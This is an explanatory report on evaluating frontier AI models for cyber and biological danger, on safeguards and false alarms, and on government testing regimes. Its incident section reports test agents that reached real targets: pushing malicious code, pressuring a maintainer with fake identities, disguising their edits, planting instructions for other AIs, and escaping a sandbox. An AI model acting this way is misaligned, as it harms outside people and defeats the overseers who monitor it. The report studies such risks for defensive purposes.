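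Models can become much more capable in a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a limited release in June 2026, failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. An open-weight model that trails the leading models by four months could therefore be much less dangerous than they are. But defenders would have only a few months to prepare before open-weight models reached the leaders' current ability.

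### Uplift to human attackers

None of these results measures uplift. AISI did not test how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and Hack The Box compared people with AI teams, not people who had AI with people who didn't. A model's success by itself does provide a rough lower bound for novices, however. Let g be the chance that a novice obtains a model that will carry out the attack and manages to set it running, and a the chance that the model then succeeds unaided. The novice's chance of success with the model is at least

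p₁ = g × a.

A novice without a model has almost no chance against a well-protected network, so p₀ is close to zero and nearly all of p₁ is uplift. For example, if g is 5% and a is 60%, the uplift is about three percentage points. Zero Energy suggests that a can be close to 100% on one simulated network with nobody defending it. It doesn't estimate a on a real network, or g, which depends mostly on safeguards and on who can get the model. AISI points out that an attacker would still have to get initial access and avoid or outpace the defenders.

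In the biology trials, novices using models often did worse than the models alone. This gap is probably smaller in hacking, where a novice can hand most of the work to the model, though a novice who interferes could still worsen the result.

Experts might gain in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. A skilled team with enough time may already be able to compromise a network like Zero Energy, in which case p₁ − p₀ is small. But the same team could use a model to attack many targets at once. A hundred attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $17,000. AISI also expects that a human steering the model could improve its results, but hasn't measured by how much.

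A controlled uplift trial on a cyber range could measure this directly, with the model working alone as a third group. Scoring would be automatic, and participants would need only a computer. The main difficulty would be choosing the range. Without a model, nearly everyone would probably fail to complete Zero Energy, as happened with the Active Site tasks, so the trial would reveal little about people with a moderate chance of success. A range that a third of the participants could complete unaided would be more useful. AISI has also developed a method for measuring how text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which addresses uplift more directly than a test of autonomous attacks does.

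### When test agents reached real targets

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the models open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

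In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, tried to plant instructions for other AI systems, and left public messages that agents in later runs found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people instead of technical barriers.

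Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, produced none. These rates are a weak basis for ranking the models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and agents built on what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes: the task was hard, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and nobody had told it to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. These causes don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that thought the people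 were part of the exercise would be a different problem from one that knew they were real, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code in either case.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* compares different failures that other testers had that summer. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In one, the model published a malicious software package that real machines downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. In a test that Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. The fictional target's name happened to match that of a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular later found that a single fault in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed.

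The OpenAI agents that entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a deliberately isolated test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions. Stronger isolation might have helped contain OpenAI's agents, but it would not have helped with AISI's, which misused access that the institute had given them.

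The difference between three cases in 141,000 runs and ten in 122 probably reflects the test conditions more than the models, since an agent with no route to the internet can't misuse it. Even a low rate is a problem when testers run models hundreds of times. If 1% of runs led to an attack on someone outside the test, 122 independent runs would have a 71% chance of producing at least one attack.

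### Realism and safety in test environments

AISI left internet access on because real attackers have it and agents need to download tools. Without it, a model might fail only because it lacked a program that any attacker could easily get. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

An offline test is less conclusive when a model fails than when it succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy without internet access, so testers don't need an online test to show that they can. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because internet access might have helped. Testers could therefore start every model offline and consider internet access only for those that fail, and only if knowing whether it helps would affect a decision. This would avoid the danger of online testing for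 models that succeed offline.

As intermediate arrangements, testers can store copies of common tools inside the closed network or allow connections only to approved sites. An approved list would not have been enough in AISI's case, because the agents acted on GitHub, a code-sharing site where they would normally get tools. The controls have to distinguish downloading from posting. Testers can also simulate the outside world, including its websites and people. In September, AISI used simulations to study unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulated attacks can't hurt anyone outside the test, but a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently.

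After the incident, AISI announced that testers would have to justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default. It also promised finer control over network connections, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By the time of the Zero Energy tests, it was running models offline and separately monitoring their actions, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

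Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes. AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, that detection after the fact "will not be enough". A monitor also has to keep up with agents that work through the night and in many runs at once, so other AI systems will probably do much of the monitoring.

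Containment itself needs testing. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can break out of a common kind of isolated environment. A month later, AISI put an agent in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, all without escaping. An agent that can tell who is testing it may also find it easier to recognise a test.

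Another problem is that companies that pay for outside testing can't inspect the environment they depend on. SC Media's commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a record of the exact setup, so that a tester who discovers a fault months later can tell each customer whether it affected their runs. Anthropic found its three cases only because it could go back through old runs. The records would also help in interpreting scores, since a model's success means something different if a fault let it reach the internet or start inside a network it was supposed to break into.

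## Testing safeguards, and models whose weights are public

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy with its cyber safeguards off, but the public gets a version with them on. A developer can defend releasing a very capable model if the safeguards keep the dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is tolerably low. An inability case relies on tests in which the model fails at the harmful task, while a control case relies on measures such as refusals, even if the model has the ability. As models improve, fewer developers can make an inability case, so safety cases depend more on how well the safeguards have been tested.

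### Measuring how strong safeguards are

The simplest measure of a safeguard is its leak rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. But a low leak rate may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If 5% of requests get through, an attacker who needs 20 answers would have to make about 400 requests, perhaps a few days' work. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, the same attacker would use up about 38 accounts, which takes more effort and leaves more evidence.

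Testers also measure how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the threat scenarios. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, then tries to get the requests answered. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. The developer adjusts and extrapolates the curves, with the adjustments accounting for protections it assessed separately, such as account bans. The aim is to show that expected large-scale harm stays below a set limit.

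The extrapolation is probably the weakest part of this method. A few paid testers can't represent the most persistent of many attackers, and if one of those attackers finds a reliable way past the safeguards and shares it, everyone else needs almost no effort to get past them.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much money it takes to jailbreak four leading models. They tested the models on CBRN, explosives and cyber requests, looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. The cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold between models. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost for those two. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a success rate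 of up to 0.3%. The test also excluded attackers who adapt to a model's replies, and Timm and colleagues present it as a minimum standard that doesn't guarantee security.

An attacker blocked by one company can switch to another with weaker safeguards. A company's safeguard tests therefore don't show how much its safeguards reduce the total risk. RAND recommends that companies and governments share warning signs, which would make it harder for a banned user to start again elsewhere.

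Leaked answers also differ in how useful they are. Graders can score them with the same rubric they use for a helpful-only model. If the helpful-only model scores 60% and the leaked answers score 20%, the safeguards have removed most of the help, but what remains could include the one step the attacker was missing.

Testers should also measure how quickly the company finds and fixes a failure. If someone discovers a new way past the safeguards every 90 days, the model is exposed a third of the time when the company takes 30 days to notice and fix each one, but only a thirtieth of the time when it takes three days. Testers can measure the delay by attacking the product without warning the people who monitor it. They also need to repeat the whole test after a fix. Timm and colleagues found that one company's newer model had none of its predecessor's failures in biology, but had about as many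 failures as its predecessor, or more, in the other four subjects.

### False alarms and blocked researchers

A company could achieve a leak rate of zero by refusing everything, so testers also need to count the legitimate requests that it blocks. False alarms are a serious problem because attackers are so rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. These are the results for 10 million requests:

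| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,900 |

The share of flags that are true is

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) = about 1%.

The filter classifies 99.9% of requests correctly, but 99 out of 100 of its flags are false alarms. Catching the harmful requests it misses would hardly change this. Reducing the share of harmless requests it flags to 0.01% would raise the share of correct flags from 1% to 9%.

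Human review helps, but it is expensive and imperfect. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours for these 10 million requests. If they judged 95% of the flags correctly, they would uphold the flags on 94 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so about five in six of the requests the company still blocked would be harmless.

The harmless requests that the filter flags would mostly come from a small group of users. If people who work on pathogens sent 10,000 of the 10 million requests and triggered half of the false alarms, the filter would flag about half of their requests. A test with ordinary users would miss this almost completely. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology requests models refuse, lists the blocking of legitimate scientific questions among the gaps in current practice.

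A second flag on the same user adds much less information than it would if the filter's errors were independent, because a virologist may trigger the filter every day for the same innocent reason. If errors were independent, and a user's requests were either all harmful or all harmless, two flags would mean a 91% chance that they were harmful. Because errors can repeat, reviewers also need evidence of another kind, such as signs that a user is hiding something.

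Even that may not reveal a user's intent. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several users whom Anthropic blocked in 2026. They had concealed their location and the purpose of their work, and one wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying a virus. Anthropic couldn't determine whether they meant harm. Concealment is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a harmless researcher might also hide their location because Claude isn't available in their country.

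Security researchers have the same difficulty. After OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards wrongly classified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

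### Vetted access

Companies can reduce these false alarms by giving verified professionals abilities that they withhold from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes, according to the Financial Times (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dario Amodei expects vetted access to be necessary for the sciences and wants to build on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials.

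OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology, medicinal chemistry and genomics, to approved users. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced expanded access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. A later offer, described in *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), gives academic laboratories that pass selection and vetting up to 30 free accounts for up to a year. Companies have little guidance on how to run such schemes. *BioTIER* notes that most policies assume a model is either public or private, and recommends different levels of access for different levels of risk.

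A developer that offers vetted access has to assess vetted and public users separately. If the pathogen researchers in the example above moved to a vetted service, the public filter would produce about 5,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The share of flags that are correct would rise only to about 2%, but far fewer scientists would lose access. The developer could also make the public filter stricter.

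The developer has to show that its checks for the vetted group keep out people who would misuse the model, because vetted users can get much more from it. Vetted users may also be the people best able to use it for harm. The biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks would probably have passed most checks of this kind.

Stolen accounts could be a bigger problem than dishonest scientists. If a model has 10,000 vetted users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the expected number of misusers is 0.01. But if criminals take over 0.1% of the accounts each year, they will steal ten accounts a year. Most of the thieves probably won't want a biological weapon, but the developer's risk estimate should include them. Testers can apply with false credentials, and they can simulate a stolen account to see how soon the developer notices.

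### Testing open-weight models as an attacker could modify them

None of these protections works reliably for an open-weight model, because people who download it can leave out the filters and account checks and remove the trained refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. An attacker may not need the skill, because other people publish modified copies. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.

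Evaluators therefore have to estimate what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before the company released its open-weight model, gpt-oss. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

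Testing the released version would have been misleading. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after OpenAI's modifications it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Overall, the modified versions performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. On SecureBio's biology tests, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five percentage points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Extra training made little difference to its cyber ability, and no model completed any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights might slightly increase the biological help available to attackers, and the findings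 contributed to its decision to release them.

The comparison with o3 is only moderately reassuring, because o3 had already outscored most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that better data and tools might have brought out more ability in gpt-oss. But they didn't modify the other open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overestimated its lead.

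OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by training it on about half as much biology-related text. It compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained without this reduction and found no substantial effect. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing all the hazardous text would work.

RAND's 2026 study of open-weight models gives more cause for concern. It examined how capable several of these models were and how easily someone could remove their safeguards. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra said that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models and that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable attackers could do it, and she isn't sure developers will manage to build tamper-resistant safeguards. She also stressed that getting information is one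 small step in a biological attack. The study shows that developers can't rely on refusals when they publish a model's weights, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

Few developers seem to test for this thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

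### The benefits of open models and the argument from added risk

Open-weight models have substantial benefits. Users can run them on their own computers and adapt them, usually at lower cost, and researchers can study them without a company's permission. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them. The companies acknowledged real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation supports this argument, though vetted access to a closed model might have worked equally well for the investigators.

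The companies also argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei disputed the claim that open models make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open models enable important research but warns that current rules aren't equipped for their risks, and it rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

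Some developers argue that only the added risk of a new model should count. If R₀ is the risk with the models that are already public, and R₁ is the risk after the new release, then

added risk = R₁ − R₀.

If an equally capable model is already public, withholding a new one hardly hinders attackers and deprives everyone else of its benefits. OpenAI gave added risk more weight for gpt-oss than it had for earlier models, because it would have few ways to intervene after release.

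This argument depends on which models attackers can already use. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a helpful-only version of o3, as an estimate of what attackers might get from o3 despite its safeguards. If those safeguards worked well, attackers couldn't get most of the helpful-only version's ability, and a new open model of equal ability would add more risk than the comparison suggests. Test scores can also miss differences that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to modify and run or how often it invents facts.

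Small increases can also add up. Suppose the best public model gives a certain attacker a 2% chance of success, and developers agree not to release anything that adds more than half a percentage point. Ten releases that each add 0.3 points would all meet this rule, but together they would raise the chance to 5%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

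A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but the developer whose model would cross the limit would have to withhold it over a small increase, while slightly weaker models from its rivals stayed public. If a developer in another country then released a similar model, withholding the first one would have achieved little more than a delay. RAND found that several of the protections it recommends against biological attacks would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

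## Government testing before release

A company that tests its own model can't see how its rivals' unreleased models perform, and it usually knows little about people planning attacks. Governments can supply some of this information. The UK and the United States each have an institute that tests models before release, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, classified process for measuring cyber abilities. Developers take part in nearly all of this testing voluntarily.

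### What a government can add

The threat scenarios behind public evaluations come mostly from past cases, such as Aum Shinrikyo, and from the judgement of outside experts. An intelligence agency may know who is looking for a weapon now and what is stopping them. If it knew that several groups had trained microbiologists but couldn't get equipment, it would care less about how well a model scores on laboratory troubleshooting than about how much the model could help someone buy equipment unnoticed.

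Government scientists can write questions whose answers come from old weapons programmes and appear in no paper or patent. A model that answers such a question correctly probably worked it out, since it is unlikely to have seen the answer in training. The method works only while the questions stay secret, including from the developer of the model being tested.

Rival companies don't normally give each other access to versions of their models that lack safeguards. A government that has agreements with several companies can put those versions through the same test with the same tools and budget, as the UK's AISI did when it ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its cyber ranges.

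A government also earns nothing from selling a model, so it has less reason than the developer to test too little. But it has its own interest in using models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after Trump's June order, that directs security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to conclude that the developer should hold it back.

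### The British and American institutes

AISI opened in 2023 and is part of the UK's technology ministry. It can't demand access to a model or block a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, though often only for a short time before release. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

AISI publishes many of its results. For Zero Energy, it named the models and gave their success rates with a long list of caveats. But it published these results after OpenAI had released both Astra models, too late to inform public debate about whether to release them.

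The American centre, part of NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the latest change followed a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

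Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI in 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

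The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose experts take part in evaluations and comment on them. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the experts come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Few companies could bring together specialists in nuclear weapons, codebreaking and infectious disease, and even fewer could show them classified material.

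The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, so outsiders don't know how many days the centre gets with each model or whether a company can stop it from publishing a result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The British institute is much larger than the American one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer's funding ratio is lower because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million. Both ratios imply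 a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Five laboratory trials as expensive as Active Site's would use nearly all of the American centre's regular budget.

Transformer also reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is imperfect evidence about the quality of the centre's work, because the centre may have shared its findings confidentially. But Transformer found that the centre had little influence over decisions, even about models it had tested. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

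### The halt to the American centre's public reports

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre could continue testing internally. Officials had also made it take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

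The story relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman responded only with a general statement about agencies working together. Later reporting supports the story. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

The halt was not total. NIST published the July assessment of Kimi K3, conducted jointly with AISI. On 24 November, it also released draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. Either the restriction had exceptions or officials now approve publications one at a time. The assessment found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, behind the leading American ones, so it may have been easier to approve than an unflattering report on an American company. If the centre published only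 what officials liked, its reports would be a poor basis for comparing models, even if each one were accurate.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. The White House removed his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

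### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cyber agency, 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order does not define the threshold. It also doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear abilities, so a model that gave novices substantial help with a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

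The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

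The 30-day period in the order ends when the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* often describe it as the period before public release. If those partners then had the model for three weeks before everyone else, the government would first have seen it up to 51 days before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered two days would also meet the order's terms. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days before public release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump put off signing it partly because he worried about competition with China.

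Thirty days is long enough for automated cyber tests. Even the slower Astra model typically solved Zero Energy in under two days, so testers could complete dozens of runs by doing several at once. Most trials with people need more than thirty days. The RAND and Active Site trials each lasted at least seven weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis.

The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: the developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The scheme could also miss dangerous open-weight models from abroad. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a foreign developer's home country. The NSA could still download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation,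 but only after its release.

Companies may also feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to follow voluntary terms, especially once their competitors have joined. The government also used other powers in the same period, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities and delaying GPT-5.6 before approving it. Seeing this happen to a rival gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licences.

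### One official, one secret standard

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Citing Axios, the Croatian news site tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and that only developers and researchers who need the criteria will receive them. Giving developers the criteria partly addresses another of Ropes & Gray's concerns, that they might not know in advance whether their models would be covered.

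Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four agencies for the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the government claimed three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, including the one for classified information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between Protect Democracy and the government.

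*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticizes the order for concentrating authority in the NSA's director. In it, Mingyan Liu argues that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Under the order, other agencies help develop the benchmark and the director must consult several officials, but none of them can overrule the director, and all work for the same administration.

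Errors are likely even if everyone is competent and honest. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 50 equally hard tasks, and a model is covered if it solves at least 30. A model that would solve 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching 30 by luck, and one that would solve 65% has about a 19% chance of falling short. An outside reviewer could ask for repeated runs or point out that there were too few tasks. Without a reviewer, a developer might never learn that its model's status was due to chance, and the public wouldn't learn that a dangerous model had been wrongly left uncovered.

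Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations before the agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they depend on the government for money rather than on developers. They could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less able to resist pressure from the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and awards many of their contracts. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to the best models is valuable and the order doesn't define who qualifies.

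The White House argues that parts of the process must stay secret because tests related to national security may contain classified information. There are good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret, besides keeping them out of training data. Other countries could use a list of the cyber abilities that most worry the NSA to learn something about the agency's methods and about weaknesses in American networks. Developers might also train a model to score just below a known threshold without making it any safer.

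None of this explains why the government should withhold the names of the companies taking part, the number of models tested or the legal basis for the scheme. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. That describes a policy without giving a security reason for it. The agencies could probably publish a short annual summary without helping an attacker. It could include how many models they had tested, how many were covered and how often reviewers disagreed.

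### Nuclear weapons

Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires even more secrecy, because the developer may not be allowed to see the questions or the answers. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A company therefore can't assemble a realistic set of questions, pay experts to write the answers and publish the model's score, as SecureBio did for virology. Even the choice of questions could reveal which problems weapons designers find hard.

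Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic provides the model in a classified environment, where government specialists question it, judge the answers and give the company only general findings and advice. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

This arrangement almost eliminates the problem of leaked questions, but it makes elicitation harder. If a model does badly, Anthropic can't read the transcripts to find out whether it lacked the knowledge, misunderstood the question or refused. The NNSA's specialists can read them, but they may know less than Anthropic does about getting a model's best performance. To get around this, the company could develop prompts and tools on unclassified physics and engineering problems, then hand them over for the classified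 test. A developer told only that there was "no serious concern" also couldn't tell whether the model was far below the worrying level or just under it, so it wouldn't know how carefully to test the next one.

Through the partnership, the NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, which Anthropic used to build a filter. A company without the government's knowledge would have had to guess what to look for. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter had classified 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. Those tests used artificial conversations, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the filter's flags would be false alarms in real use.

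Secret testing of this kind is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for biology. Few people outside government know how to design a nuclear weapon, so closing the test to outsiders excludes few qualified critics. In biology, most of the relevant experts work in universities and companies, and they would be unable to scrutinize a wholly classified test.

### Legal duties to test

The most demanding law is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,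 whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Under its safety chapter, every signatory must assess risks that include CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and is generally expected to involve independent outside evaluators. The Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model and test it, a power that neither AISI nor the American centre has. But developers don't need the office's approval before release, and most of what they report to it stays confidential.

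California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a particular test or set a pass mark, so a developer could satisfy it with a weak evaluation as long as it described it honestly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, applies from January 2027.

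| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who tests | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Government staff | Selected results, sometimes only after release |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No | Government staff, with experts from TRAINS | Little since June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The NSA and other agencies | Almost nothing so far |
| NNSA nuclear tests | No | Cleared government specialists | That tests take place, but not the results |
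| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, and the AI Office if it chooses | Little, since reports go mainly to the AI Office |
| California's law | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer | The developer's own summary |

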